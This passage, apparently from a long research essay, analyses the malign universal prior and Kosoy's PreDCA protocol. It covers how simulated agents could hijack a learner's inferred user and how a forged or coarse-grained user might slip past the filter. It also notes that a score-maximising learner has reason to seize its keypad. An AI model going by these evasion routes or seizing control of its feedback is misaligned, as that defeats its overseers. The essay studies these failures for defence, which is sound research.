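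Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback and said it came closer to the central issue than his own explanation had. He thought catastrophes were a side issue, though, because he saw feedback as information. In his view, the designers need to know the right decision in every class of problems that a malign agent could recognise, so that they can include examples of each class in the training data. Christiano answered that they also need to find the relevant cases. They can search for them in advance, by trying to construct inputs on which the system misbehaves, or correct the system's mistakes as they happen. If the search misses a case where a single mistake is fatal, people could die the first time the system meets it, even if they can judge any given case correctly.

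### Induction with a time limit

No machine can compute the exact universal prior, and one commenter on Wyeth's post preferred to reason about a computable version. This cut-off induction gives every program of some fixed length equal starting weight and stops each one after a fixed number of steps. Simple hypotheses still have an advantage, because many long programs behave like the same short program with unused bits at the end.

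Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves an error bound for induction of this kind. A forecaster's loss on an observation is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so giving the outcome one chance in eight costs three bits. For any program q that fits within the limits,

learner's expected total loss ≤ q's expected total loss + length of q

The learner therefore does almost as well as the best predictor that runs fast enough. The proof doesn't assume that the learner's inputs always come from the same distribution, so the bound still holds when the learner moves to unfamiliar conditions.

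Under Wyeth's post, another commenter objected that a time limit would exclude our universe, which takes far too much computation to simulate. The surviving programs would not be theories of the world, and one of them might be a clever predictor with goals of its own. The defender of cut-off induction answered that the error bounds rule this out. The objector disagreed, because a program with goals can also predict extremely well and can wait indefinitely before making a false prediction. It could also mispredict the results of actions that the learner is unlikely to take. The objector said they might pay $400 for a post explaining why the bounds exclude such programs.

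The defender replied that the bound covers the total expected error over all the data, and conceded that it fails on real hardware, where a program might try to trick the machine that runs it. The objector had already accepted the formula for the bound. The objector was right that a program with goals could stay well below the permitted total and still choose when to err, because the bound doesn't determine when errors occur.

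The time limit also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the best honest program only approximates the world and loses a thousandth of a bit more per observation than a perfect forecaster would. After a million observations, the right-hand side of the bound has grown by 1,000 bits, so the learner's room for error is no longer fixed. A program with goals that predicts slightly better than the approximation would build up a lead. It could then give odds of about a million to one in favor of a false statement, lose 20 bits when the statement proved false, and remain ahead.

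The objector's point about actions not taken applies even without a time limit. Leike observes that an agent generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes, because it receives no evidence about them. A malign hypothesis might predict that everyone dies if the learner consults its user. The learner then avoids consulting her, so no observation ever contradicts the prediction.

### Rare moments and restarted simulations

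Wyeth had a different reason to think that simulators' chances get worse over time. He expects them to intervene at pivotal moments, which have short descriptions. Fewer than 1,024 descriptions are shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than 1,024 moments can have one. Those moments make up at most about one in a thousand of the first million, and at most about one in a billion of the first trillion. As pivotal moments become rarer and pass without interference, the learner should conclude that it isn't in a simulation whose simulators intervene.

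Wyeth didn't think this settled the matter, because description lengths grow slowly. Picking out an arbitrary second in a century takes about 32 bits, and picking one out in a million years takes only about 45. The possibility of simulators could affect the learner for many years, especially around important moments.

Dai had already suggested a way for the simulators to keep up. They can stop a simulation some time after interfering with it and use the freed computing power to start a new one from an untouched copy of the learner's world. Suppose they run a trillion simulations and interfere with 1 per cent of them each day. A learner that sees no interference for 1,000 days can rule out all but about 43 million of the original trillion. But if the simulators replace each simulation they interfere with by a fresh copy that shares the learner's history so far, a trillion candidates remain.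 Dai concluded that the simulations' combined weight doesn't fall relative to the real world's.

Under the universal prior, this can't continue forever. Each new simulation needs its own pointer, and short pointers run out for the same reason that pivotal moments do. The weights of all the hypotheses also add up to no more than 1, so the total weight of simulations that have yet to interfere must shrink towards zero as their interference moves further into the future. The intended hypothesis keeps its original weight. Restarting can still delay the decline for a very long time, which may be all the simulators need.

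### When the odds never change

An identification hijack gives the learner no such moment to wait for. Let h₁ be the malign hypothesis and h₂ the intended one. When observation xₙ arrives, Bayes' rule updates their odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(xₙ | earlier data, h₁) / P(xₙ | earlier data, h₂)

If both hypotheses give every observation the same probability, the fraction is always 1 and the odds never change. The toy pair stays at 1,024 to 1 even after a billion observations.

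One reader of Wyeth's post noted that when simulations can't be told apart from reality, "nothing happens during Bayesian updating".

More data eliminates other hypotheses, which makes the learner more confident in the malign one. If the toy pair begins with half the total weight and the data then eliminates every hypothesis outside the pair, the malign hypothesis's share rises from just under 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

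All of this is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem. The "true source" in the theorem is a probability distribution over data, and h₁ and h₂ are two programs that compute the same distribution. K(μ) is the length of the shortest such program, so in the toy example it is at most 290 bits. The malign hypothesis tightens the bound from about 104 to about 101. A learner that puts nearly all its weight on h₁ can predict every observation correctly while it works for the forged agent. Leike reports a stronger form of convergence, in which the universal mixture's predictions about the whole future approach those of any computable source, but this result also concerns only data.

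The result holds only if the predictions match. If the malign hypothesis predicts slightly worse, losing on average a thousandth of a bit per day, its ten-bit lead lasts 10,000 days, or about 27 years. A lead of 100 bits would last about 270 years. Simulators who want lasting influence must therefore avoid even small, regular errors in their copy of the learner's data. But the two hypotheses need to agree only about observations the learner actually makes, not about the results of experiments it never performs.

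### Questioning the user

A learner could ask its user what she wants, or whether it has identified the right person, but her answers are only more data. If the simulators have computed her replies correctly, her answers don't change the odds that the agent is forged.

Suppose the identification rule selects whatever causes the keystrokes, which in h₁ means the simulators. The user types, "I am the person at this desk, and nobody outside this world speaks for me." In h₂ the learner takes this as a statement by its user, but in h₁ it takes it as something the simulators caused to appear, and continues to infer their wishes from everything else it believes about them. The sentence would help only if the designers had built the rule so that such a statement could change which agent it selects.

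Questions can expose a careless forgery. If the simulators have replaced the user with a crude copy that has no settled opinions, she may give answers in a long conversation about her childhood that the copy wouldn't give. Questions can also expose an altered copy whose new wishes affect what it says. If the alteration changes one answer in 1,000 and the learner draws its questions at random, the chance that 1,000 questions fail to expose it is about 37 per cent, and the chance that 10,000 fail is about 0.005 per cent.

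But the simulators can answer every question as the original user would and alter only wishes that remain untested, such as what she would want in a thousand years, or how she would weigh her own interests against those of people not yet born. Asking her about these things now shows only what she says now. The learner still has to infer what she would want after long reflection, and her later answers will come too late to correct that inference.

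### Training on labelled examples

Designers could instead show the learner many pictures, each labelled by whether the user is in it. Solomonoff's original bound helps little here, because it depends on the complexity of the whole data stream, including the pictures. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The distinction is simple, but any realistic model of how films come about would be enormously complex.

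If a program of k bits assigns the labels and runs within a fixed time limit, the squared errors on the labels alone provably add up to at most a constant times k³ log⁴ k, whatever the pictures are. So a learner can become very good at labelling pictures of its user without having to model everything else in them. The sum of the unsquared errors can still grow without limit, though very slowly, even if every correct label is "no".

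The labels still don't settle what the word "user" refers to. One classifier might look for the woman in the picture and another for whoever controls her. In h₁ these are different agents, but both classifiers assign the same label to every image, so more images won't separate them. The reader who doubted that a human in the Holy One's place would abandon El'Azar raised the same difficulty. People seem to learn from a lot of unlabelled experience plus some labelled examples of good things to do. The Holy One's examples would make her equally attached to helping El'Azar, helping her summoner and repairing the cosmos, until she came to believe that El'Azar wasn't her summoner. The reader's confidence that she would then stay loyal to El'Azar depends on how human minds generalise, and labels alone don't give an idealised learner that tendency.

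Labels can do more if the designers change the learner's task. The learner could choose actions by predicting the score that will be typed on a particular keypad after the user has seen the result, instead of looking for an agent and inferring a utility function. A forged agent can then influence the learner only if h₁ predicts a wrong score, and the next score typed can refute that prediction. This turns the identification hijack into a prediction hijack, so Solomonoff's bound applies again. Some defences build on such bounds by requiring several hypotheses to agree before the learner acts. Christiano's objection about missing feedback also applies again, since nobody can type a score for a plan whose result arrives after the user has died. A learner that optimises only the number on the keypad also has a further reason to take control of the keypad.

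## PreDCA: detecting candidates and discarding suspicious hypotheses

Observation can't separate two hypotheses that predict the same pixels, but the learner can also examine the hypotheses themselves, and only one of the two contains simulators. Vanessa Kosoy's 2022 protocol PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, uses this difference. The learner does the following with each hypothesis in its prior:

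1. It lists the precursors, the agents that could have prevented the learner from coming into existence.
2. It classifies each precursor as benign, malign or irrelevant.
3. If any precursor is malign, it discards the whole hypothesis.
4. Otherwise, it infers what the benign precursors want.

The learner then combines the utility functions from all the hypotheses that remain, and acts on the result.

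### Finding agents inside a hypothesis

The protocol relies on two tools from *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, whose hypotheses describe a universe and the programs running in it without privileging any observer. The first tool, the bridge transform, identifies which programs a universe runs. A program counts as running if a different output from it would have changed the physical world. For example, if a robot turns left when program P outputs 0 and right when P outputs 1, the robot's universe runs P.

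The second tool measures how well a program fits the description "an agent that wants U", where U is a utility function. Draw a policy at random, a policy being a complete plan of what to do in every situation. Let p be the probability that the random policy achieves at least as much utility as the program's own policy. The program's score is

log₂(1/p) − K(U)

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. If only one random policy in a million does as well, the first term is about 20 bits, and if U takes 12 bits to describe, the score is 8. The learner favours whichever U gives the highest score.

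Without the penalty K(U), every object would count as a perfect agent. A table scores extremely well on a utility function that rewards being exactly that table, but such a function has to describe the whole table, so its penalty is large. The penalty also favors the simpler of two goals that fit the same behavior. If Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket, her goal could be to take those four items in that order, but "take red things" also fits and is shorter.

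One reader suspected that the penalty could be too weak. If the random policies choose every action with equal probability, the utility function "do exactly what this brain would do" earns n bits after a person has made n yes-or-no choices. Once n exceeds B, the number of bits needed to describe the brain, this useless answer gets a positive score, which rises with every further choice. Drawing the random policies from a distribution that favours short programs avoids the problem, because a random policy then copies the brain with a probability of about 2^(−B). The first term is therefore at most about B, and the penalty cancels it.

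*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) develops the measure further and considers versions with such a distribution. In it, Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's policy determines its utility function, apart from a limited kind of ambiguity. She later added that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. So even if the learner identifies the right user, the theory doesn't yet guarantee that it can work out what that user wants.

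### Precursors

An agent H in the hypothesis, other than the learner G, is a precursor of G if H could have followed some policy under which G's program would never have run. The definition covers the engineer who switched G on, but also her cat, which could have chewed through the power cable, and any distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago.

Simulators qualify too, however good their forgery. They can make a forged agent resemble the user in every respect that an identification rule tests, but they can still withhold the simulation, and they can't attack without that ability. Having a harmless delegate take the last step in launching the simulation doesn't help them either, because whoever appointed the delegate could also have prevented the launch. The learner therefore needs to notice only that somebody in the hypothesis is running a simulation, not which agent is forged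 or how.

The precursor test also stops the learner from creating an agent that is easy to please and adopting it as the user, because an agent whose existence depends on the learner's policy never counts as a precursor. The learner also gains nothing by changing the people who built it, because the programs it examines were running before anyone switched it on, and later changes to those people don't affect them.

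### When the simulators' choice is certain

The test can miss a simulator who was certain to run the simulation. The reason involves how an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some probabilities unspecified, by using a set of probability distributions with no odds between them. This is known as Knightian uncertainty, and the agent responds by preparing for the worst distribution in the set.

To evaluate the counterfactual "H follows policy σ", the learner keeps only the part of the hypothesis in which H follows σ. If H is certain to create G, the hypothesis has no part in which H does otherwise, so the learner can't check whether G would run in that case. Deterministic physics doesn't by itself cause this problem, because a physicalist hypothesis can leave open what H's program outputs even if that output determines everything else.

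Kosoy thought a hypothesis that fixes H's choice might be so long that its weight hardly matters. She also considered a hypothesis that leaves the choice completely open. The worst case is then that the learner never exists, and none of its actions can improve on that, so the hypothesis has little effect on how it acts. In the intermediate case, simulators run the learner only if they expect it to behave in a certain way. This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects a player to choose. The precursor test works in this case, which is also the one the malign-prior argument mostly describes, since simulators want learners they can influence.

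For the remaining cases, Kosoy proposed "soft counterfactuals", which use vaguer versions of the hypothesis. For instance, "the simulators run G" might become "the simulators run G or something else". The learner mixes all the vaguer versions in its prior, weighted by simplicity, then applies the counterfactual to the mixture and rescales the result. Some of these versions leave H's choice open, so the test has something to examine. Still, the first concern on Kosoy's list was that the definition of a precursor may have "major conceptual holes".

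### Benign, malign or irrelevant

The classifier has to classify humans as benign, find at least one malign precursor in most malign hypotheses by weight, and treat non-human agents in the learner's real past, such as the cat, as irrelevant. Kosoy suggested clues it could use, including a precursor's intelligence by the agency measure, its computing power, a rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and whatever the designers know about earlier AIs. Simulators who can compute a whole planet ought to stand out. But she had no concrete plan for building the classifier, because it would need knowledge outside computer science.

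Kosoy's outline discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. If aliens who could have invaded Earth really exist, a classifier that followed this outline literally would discard the intended hypothesis, because those aliens would count as precursors. To avoid this, the classifier would have to distinguish aliens who left Earth alone from aliens who are simulating it.

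The reverse problem arises if the simulators in a malign hypothesis are human, or similar enough to pass for human. A classifier that treats all humans as benign would then keep the hypothesis and give some weight to the simulators' wishes. Kosoy saw that the protocol might serve every human who ever lived, "and maybe some hominids", so she added a way to single out the user by how quickly an agent and the learner affect each other. She still thought the search for malign agents was needed, because simulators might arrange for one of their own to be the closest by this measure.

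### How good the filter must be

Suppose the malign hypotheses outweigh the intended one by m to 1, and the filter misses a fraction ε of the malign weight but always keeps the intended hypothesis. The intended hypothesis then has a share of

1 / (1 + εm)

of what is left. For this to be one half, ε must equal 1/m. In the toy pair, m is 1,024, so the filter has to remove over 99.9 per cent of the malign weight. If the intended hypothesis is to hold 99 per cent of what remains, the filter can miss only about one part in 100,000. With a gap of 100 bits, the saving Kosoy used as an illustration in her interview with Filan, even a half share requires the filter to miss no more than one part in 2^100, or about 8 parts in 10^31.

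Nobody could confirm an error rate like that by testing the classifier on examples. Designers would need an argument that simulators can't get past the filter. If the shortest malign hypothesis that passes the filter is b bits longer than the shortest malign hypothesis overall, roughly 2^(−b) of the malign weight survives. The filter is good enough if b is at least the malign lead, which is 10 bits in the toy pair.

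Writing a disguise into the program could easily add more than 100 bits, which is only about a dozen characters of text. But the simulators can work out the disguise themselves. Xu made a similar point about false predictions, which need no extra line in the program if the inhabitants decide to make them. The value of b then depends on how few civilisations can get past the classifier, whose code the simulators can study. If one in 1,000 can, b is about 10, which brings the toy odds back to even but only reduces a 100-bit lead to 90 bits.

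A filter that wrongly discards the intended hypothesis does even more damage. Suppose it also removes all but a billionth of the malign weight. If nothing else survives, the remaining malign hypotheses have all the weight, and the learner works entirely for the forged agents.

Kosoy doesn't expect the filter to have to handle a gap of 100 bits, because physicalist hypotheses need no bridge rule, which leaves simulators fewer bits to save. How much the filter has to do depends on the size of the remaining gap.

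### Adding up the wishes or voting on them

Kosoy offers two ways to combine the utility functions of the benign precursors across the remaining hypotheses. The learner can put the functions on a common scale and add them, though Kosoy leaves the choice of scale open. Or it can hold a vote on policies, weighting each hypothesis's votes by its probability. The voting rule is a maximal lottery, which picks a policy at random, with the probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the lottery by majority vote on average.

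Suppose a malign hypothesis is not discarded and holds one third of the weight, while the intended hypothesis holds two thirds. One action raises the user's utility by 0.1, and another raises the forged agent's by 0.3. In a weighted sum, the first action scores 0.067 and the second 0.1, so the learner picks the second and neglects its user. In a vote weighted the same way, the first action wins by two to one.

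But if the malign hypothesis held just over half the votes, it would win every time, however little the forged agent stood to gain. A learner that votes therefore needs only to get the intended hypothesis above one half. Every reduction in malign weight helps a learner that adds, but a forged agent with any weight left can still win when it has much to gain and the user has little to lose.

### One user in a tight causal loop

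By late 2022, Kosoy no longer thought the protocol needed a model of human cognition or mechanisms for pruning malign hypotheses. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she renamed it Physicalist Superimitation, meaning that the AI pursues the same goals as the person it imitates but is much better at it.

The new version identifies the user by a loop of cause and effect. Suppose the AI is switched on in a room with one person, who can read everything it puts on a screen and whom it can watch through a camera. She and the AI affect each other almost at once, and the AI has no such connection with any other agent early in its history. Kosoy had earlier suggested measuring such influence by imagining that one agent acts at random and calculating how much the other's observations would reveal about those actions.

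The steps are now simpler. In each hypothesis, the AI identifies all the agents and then looks for the user among them. It discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or several. Otherwise, it infers the user's utility function from her program as it was before the AI began to affect her. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses.

An optional second round uses Nash bargaining, a standard rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. The AI takes the first round's policy as the fallback and, among policies that make the possible users better off, chooses the one that maximizes the product of their gains. Kosoy added this round because the simple version doesn't allow trade between users in different hypotheses. The second round doesn't protect against a forged agent that has survived the filter, because that agent takes part in the bargaining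 and can't end up worse off than under the fallback.

A user is any agent whose loop with the AI is tighter than a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is two seconds, and a signal from the AI takes half a second to reach the person and return, but a hundredth of a second to reach a simulator and return. A rule that picked the tightest loop would choose the simulator. Under the threshold rule, both count as users, and the AI discards the hypothesis.

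The same strictness could eliminate the intended hypothesis if a second agent is in the room. Kosoy warns that designers must set the agency threshold correctly and keep other agents out of the room, or they risk the AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist merges with an insect that gets into his teleporter. She leaves extending the method to groups of users as an exercise for the reader.

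### Simulators with a faster loop

In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, Soto (2022) looked for ways around the protocol. He first suggested that simulators could introduce microscopic variations that respond to the AI's behaviour from moment to moment and affect what it perceives. They could also slow the simulation down so that, by the AI's clock, they read the AI's outputs sooner than the simulated person does, which would make their loop tighter than the user's. Kosoy replied in the comments that, under the threshold rule, a tighter loop would only add a second user.

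Soto then asked whether simulators could keep themselves inside the threshold while pushing the human outside it. This would leave exactly one user, the wrong one, and the hypothesis would survive. Kosoy said they couldn't, because a simulation has to match what the AI would see in the real world, or observation will refute it. It must therefore compute the AI and the user responding to each other, so the simulators can't loosen that interaction.

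He wasn't fully satisfied, because the AI doesn't know every detail of its surroundings. It can't observe most of the user's brain, for example, and simulators could make small changes there to delay her response to the AI. Kosoy answered that a slightly slower signal would still leave the user inside the threshold. This answer holds as long as the threshold is well above the user's normal delay. To push her beyond it, the simulators would have to slow her visibly, and the camera would record a delay that the intended hypothesis doesn't predict.

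### A user simulated too coarsely to count

Kosoy then raised a problem that worried her more. The simulation might contain only a coarse-grained version of the user, detailed enough to fool the AI's sensors but not to register as an agent. A simulator inside the threshold would then be the only user in the hypothesis, and the AI would serve it.

Whether the crude version is detected depends on which programs the simulation runs, and Soto had also questioned how the bridge transform determines this. Suppose one program tries to show that a mathematical theory is consistent by finding a model of it, while another looks for a contradiction in the same theory. If one succeeds, the other must fail. Even if a universe runs only the second program, changing the first's output in a counterfactual still changes that universe, because the two outputs are logically linked. He therefore thinks the bridge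 transform finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, which may include some that nobody is running.

He gave a gruesome example in which the second program simulates a room where a person gets an electric shock if a contradiction turns up. The program reports only whether the person screamed. Running the first program gives equivalent information, so he asked whether a computer running it also contains a person. Kosoy said it doesn't, because a simulated person produces many outputs besides the scream, and a computer without those outputs contains no person.

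This is a good answer for the room, but it makes the coarse user a bigger problem. By the same reasoning, if simulators compute only the user's keystrokes and the surface of her face, the hypothesis may contain no user. Kosoy suggested that the protocol might need a definition of a coarse-grained agent, so that such figures could count as candidates. Alternatively, any figure good enough to fool the AI might have to be a real agent with similar wishes, which would solve the problem. Kosoy thought settling this would probably require more of the mathematics.

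*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* again calls the objection unclear, because the AI must be unable to tell the crude simulation from reality, and suggests a detector that accepts low-fidelity versions of the user. Such a detector would find two users in the malign hypothesis, the crude simulation and the simulator, so the AI would discard that hypothesis. But the detector might also find extra agents near the real user, such as a fly or a program on the user's laptop, and the AI would then discard the intended hypothesis too. The designers need a setting that accepts every crude simulation able to fool the AI and nothing else near the user, and no one has shown that such a setting exists.

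A user simulated in full detail can also be a forgery. The simulators could edit wishes that she hasn't yet revealed, start the simulation and then stay out of it. They would have no tight loop with the AI, so the altered woman would be the only user and the AI would keep the hypothesis. The original classifier could have caught these simulators, because they are still precursors. Kosoy no longer uses it and relies instead on her conjecture that the AI and its user will come to share beliefs about the world.

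### Whether any filter can search so large a space

Soto's main doubt applies to every version of the filter. To find the truth, the AI has to consider an enormous range of hypotheses. Since its hypotheses determine its actions, this range might be about as large as the space of possible programs for the AI itself. The original problem was finding a safe program in that space, so he suspected that PreDCA had replaced one search with another that was no smaller. He thought a model of human cognition wouldn't help much, because it would have to be extremely precise to exclude all the attackers who could resemble humans. It could also describe only how humans compute, not what they are physically made of.

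Kosoy answered that a large variety of attacks doesn't make defence impossible. Cryptographers have protocols that resist every possible attack if the model's assumptions hold and widely believed conjectures about hard computational problems are true. She hopes to turn her informal arguments into a theorem of this kind, or at least a well-supported conjecture. Soto accepted the point.

Such a theorem would have to cover attacks nobody has thought of, as proofs in cryptography do. A typical cryptographic proof shows that anyone who breaks the protocol could also solve a problem widely believed to be too hard to solve. But these proofs usually assume that the attacker has limited computing power and doesn't know a secret key. Simulators may have enormous computers, and they know everything in the learner's code, so a proof for PreDCA would have to use something that every malign hypothesis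 must contain. Kosoy's answer about the loop has this form, since any simulation that fits the data must compute the AI and the user responding to each other. The coarse user is the exception that a proof would have to rule out.

Even a proof would protect only a system that meets its assumptions. Kosoy notes that a provably secure protocol doesn't help someone who uses their birthday as a password.

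### Attackers in the updating procedure

A filter that inspects hypotheses can't find an attacker hidden outside them. Kosoy had argued that any unwanted optimiser (a program with its own goals that arises inside the AI) must be part of a hypothesis, because an AI of this design learns only hypotheses and then calculates its actions from them. Soto wasn't sure. If the AI tried every hypothesis in turn, its search procedure would be too simple to hide an optimiser. But a practical AI might use complicated shortcuts to revise its hypotheses, and an optimiser could arise in those shortcuts. It could then favour hypotheses that model the user slightly wrongly, with errors that are chosen to change the AI's actions but might look like ordinary modelling errors.

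Kosoy replied that the AI will use an algorithm with a proved, or at least conjectured, mathematical guarantee of converging on the correct hypothesis with high probability, rather than a collection of shortcuts. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning methods.

She treats programs that hack the AI's own computer as a separate problem. She hopes to give the AI reasonable prior beliefs about side effects, such as that the vast majority of programs don't hack the computer they run on. The AI would then be willing to run programs without being overconfident that they are safe. More work on securing the computer would make this balance easier to find.

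Soto said he had underestimated the role of mathematical guarantees. Another reader was less impressed and complained that the protocol seemed to solve the problem by assuming a perfect theory of learning. Soto had some of the same doubts. He thought the central piece was missing and that people should be suspicious of optimism until Kosoy published it.

To protect the user, a theorem would also have to show that the AI converges on hypotheses in which it identifies her correctly. Convergence on correct predictions alone would leave the toy pair at 1,024 to 1.

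### Revisions since 2023

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the protocol as an informal model, inspired by mathematics but not yet rigorous. The next stage would be a toy model with rigorous definitions but completely unrealistic assumptions. Researchers would then gradually make those assumptions more realistic before anyone built a system. Kosoy has since renamed the protocol again, to Computational Superimitation (COSI).

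The largest repair to PreDCA is to its underlying theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism. In the first version of the theory, an agent could never prefer that a program not run, which made it hard to represent a user who wants less suffering in the world, if suffering consists of certain programs running. In a later review of progress, Kosoy called this by far the biggest issue with the framework, and therefore with the protocol. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents new definitions that remove the restriction, but they don't settle the status of the coarse user.

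Research on the protocol itself has been a lower priority. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated request for money to hire a third researcher, calls Physicalist Superimitation one candidate approach to alignment. It lists her group's main subjects as learning from regularities that combine in many ways, agents that reason about their own computations, and interactions among several agents.

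She has also said she hopes to build a superintelligent AI based on COSI or a successor, but only after much more theoretical work, including tests of its assumptions on scaled-down models. Her group would support a global moratorium that also applied to its own work. Without one, she wouldn't promise to wait for academic consensus if other projects were about to build an unaligned superintelligence.

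## Physicalist hypotheses and the conjecture that user and AI must agree

PreDCA's filtering task is manageable only if malign hypotheses don't start with an enormous advantage in prior probability. Kosoy thinks they won't, because hypotheses in infra-Bayesian physicalism don't need a bridge rule, which is where simulators save most of their bits.

### Beliefs about physics and programs together

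A Cartesian hypothesis predicts the learner's pixels, while a physicalist hypothesis describes the physical world, whether as atoms, quantum fields, cells in the Game of Life or something else, and what every program would output if run. A learner can be as uncertain about the programs' outputs as about the physical world, since nobody knows the result of a long calculation before doing it. Kosoy and Appel call a complete list of outputs, one for each program, a computational universe. A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about which physical state and which computational universe are real.

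A physicalist hypothesis can link what a program outputs to the state of the physical world. Suppose a program P outputs 0 or 1, and the computer that runs it lights a lamp only when the output is 1. The hypothesis then allows "P outputs 0 and the lamp is dark" and "P outputs 1 and the lamp is lit", and excludes the other two combinations.

The bridge transform, which PreDCA uses to find the programs running in a universe, relies on such links. P is definitely running if its two possible outputs lead to worlds that can always be told apart. In an intermediate case, the lamp might light with probability 0.9 when P outputs 1 and 0.2 when P outputs 0. These probabilities differ by 0.7, so the chance that P isn't running is at most 0.3.

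The transform works only if the learner has Knightian uncertainty about P's output. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities it fails, giving the result that more or less every program is always running.

The learner finds itself in the same way. Its own program, G, takes the history of its observations and actions and outputs the next action. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that has to decide which hand to raise when it sees a red room. If the physical world would differ depending on whether G outputs "left" or "right" for the input "red room", then the universe runs G on that input, which means the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The hypothesis doesn't have to specify which camera belongs to the agent or how light becomes pixel values. G and the bridge transform are the same for every hypothesis, so they don't make one hypothesis longer than another.

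Filan asked how hard it is to specify the link between programs and physics. Kosoy answered that the prior starts with every possible link and the learner narrows them down with evidence. A link that gave one particular robot a special role would have to describe that robot's program, which adds about as many bits as its source code contains. This makes the hypothesis that physics changes when a towel covers the camera very complex, whereas it is simple for a Cartesian learner.

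A value learner also has to find its user, which can again require a bridge rule. Suppose the designers define the user's wishes in everyday terms, and each hypothesis includes a translation from physics into those terms. Simulators could write an everyday picture of our world directly into the microscopic states of their own universe, which would make the translation very short. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by defining values in terms of programs. An agent that cares about happy people cares whether the universe runs certain programs and what they output. Programs mean the same thing in every hypothesis, so no translation is needed. Such an agent can't value a physical object above an accurate simulation of it, so it must treat a faithful copy of the user as being as good as the original.

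### The bit count without pointers

If no bits are needed to point at the learner, the intended hypothesis in the toy table needs only its 100 bits of physics, and the malign one needs at least 120. The odds change from 1,024 to 1 for the malign hypothesis to at least a million to one against it, much as they did under Christiano's proposal to weigh worlds without regard to the learner's data stream. The 120 bits are a minimum because the simulators must also run G on the history the learner has actually observed, and ensuring this may take more bits.

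The number of simulations no longer matters, because the theory depends only on whether a universe runs G on a given history, not on how many times. Kosoy defended this to Filan with the example of two servers in separate rooms, which look like two copies of an AI. Someone moves them into the same room, then replaces them with one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. There is no clear point at which two copies become one. On this view, Dai's trillion replicas count for no more than one, and Matolcsi's millions of simulated Oracles gain no advantage from their number. Real copies of the learner don't add weight to the intended hypothesis either.

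Ignoring the number of copies can let a single simulated copy mislead the agent. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* includes a provisional rule for selfish agents, which care only about their own experiences. If several copies exist in one universe and have different outcomes, the best-off copy determines the score. Simulators in the same universe as the real agent could exploit this rule by offering one simulated copy a generous reward for obedience. If obeying them ruined the real agent but richly rewarded the simulated one, the agent would score obedience by the reward alone. Kosoy and Appel call the rule somewhat arbitrary, but they use similar best-case rules for agents with other goals.

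The reversal in the toy example also depends on the simulators' physics taking more bits to describe than ours. If their universe takes 90 bits, the malign hypothesis is again ahead by 1,024 to 1. When Kosoy explained the attack to Filan, she began with a universe whose laws are somewhat simpler than ours. About a million separate malign universes of 120 bits each would together also match the intended hypothesis.

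Acausal attacks on a physicalist agent remain possible, but Kosoy and Appel conclude in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that malign hypotheses "are not overwhelmingly likely compared to the true hypothesis". That would make the remaining attacks easier for other defences to handle. The claim is informal, because the paper establishes the basic properties of the bridge transform but doesn't define a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses or prove that a physicalist agent learns faster than a Cartesian one.

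### What simulators could still gain

Christiano agreed with Kosoy that dropping bridge rules takes away one advantage of malign hypotheses, but he didn't think it solved the problem. Wentworth had traced the problem to worlds that react to the learner, where Solomonoff's guarantee fails, and Christiano saw dropping bridge rules as a separate change that doesn't restore the guarantee. He also thought malign hypotheses would still gain a large advantage from aiming at influential decisions. Simulators take little interest in other decisions, so a learner that finds itself making an influential one has some reason to suspect that simulators are involved. In his view, ruling out malign hypotheses basically requires his own approach of weighing worlds by what the agent values in them.

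Kosoy said that without bridge rules, only the laws of physics are left to explain, and she didn't see what simulators would explain about those that the true hypothesis doesn't. This is a good reply to the argument as the toy table presents it. In the table, aiming at important decisions helped because it reduced the number of bits needed to point at the learner, and a physicalist hypothesis doesn't need those bits.

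But the benefit could return in another form. A physicalist learner doesn't take its own existence for granted, so a hypothesis has more influence on its choices if it makes the learner's existence likely. Kosoy and Appel count this as a strength, because it lets an agent learn from theories about its origins, such as evolution. It should also keep the learner from being wrongly surprised that it is a robot, the problem that changed Wyeth's mind. But simulators might exploit it. Suppose the chance events of our history produce this exact program with probability 2^(−50), while simulators who look for influential programs run it with probability 2^(−20). The malign hypothesis then gains 30 bits, which outweighs the 20 extra bits needed to describe its physics, so it leads by 10 bits again.

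Those probabilities are invented, and the effect may not exist. If the real universe is so large that it almost certainly produces the program somewhere, simulators can't make the program's existence much more likely. They may also lose influence by running too many versions of the learner's history. Kosoy and Appel point out that if every history happens whatever it does, the agent has little reason under the hypothesis to prefer one policy to another. Kosoy's question therefore doesn't quite settle the matter, because a hypothesis may have to account for which programs get run as well as the laws of physics.

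Kosoy told Christiano that her theory already does roughly what he wanted, since it compares whole policies instead of asking what the agent should expect to experience. Christiano replied that any approach that judges policies by their consequences seemed fine to him, and that he might not understand how a physicalist agent differed from other agents that do this. If it doesn't differ, the protection comes from the decision rule, and he had warned that this protection fails when an agent has to learn its values from a human. Kosoy hopes that in that case the AI and the human will end up with the same beliefs.

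### The agreement conjecture

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior and their opinions are common knowledge between them, those opinions must be equal. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the theorem doesn't cover Cartesian agents, because each has a prior defined from its own point of view. The Holy One and the milkmaid can therefore live through the same events and reach different conclusions about simulators.

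Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents would agree. She describes two agents, Alice and Bobcat, who come to hold compatible beliefs, however complicated the translation between their viewpoints, under five conditions:

1. They share the same physical universe.
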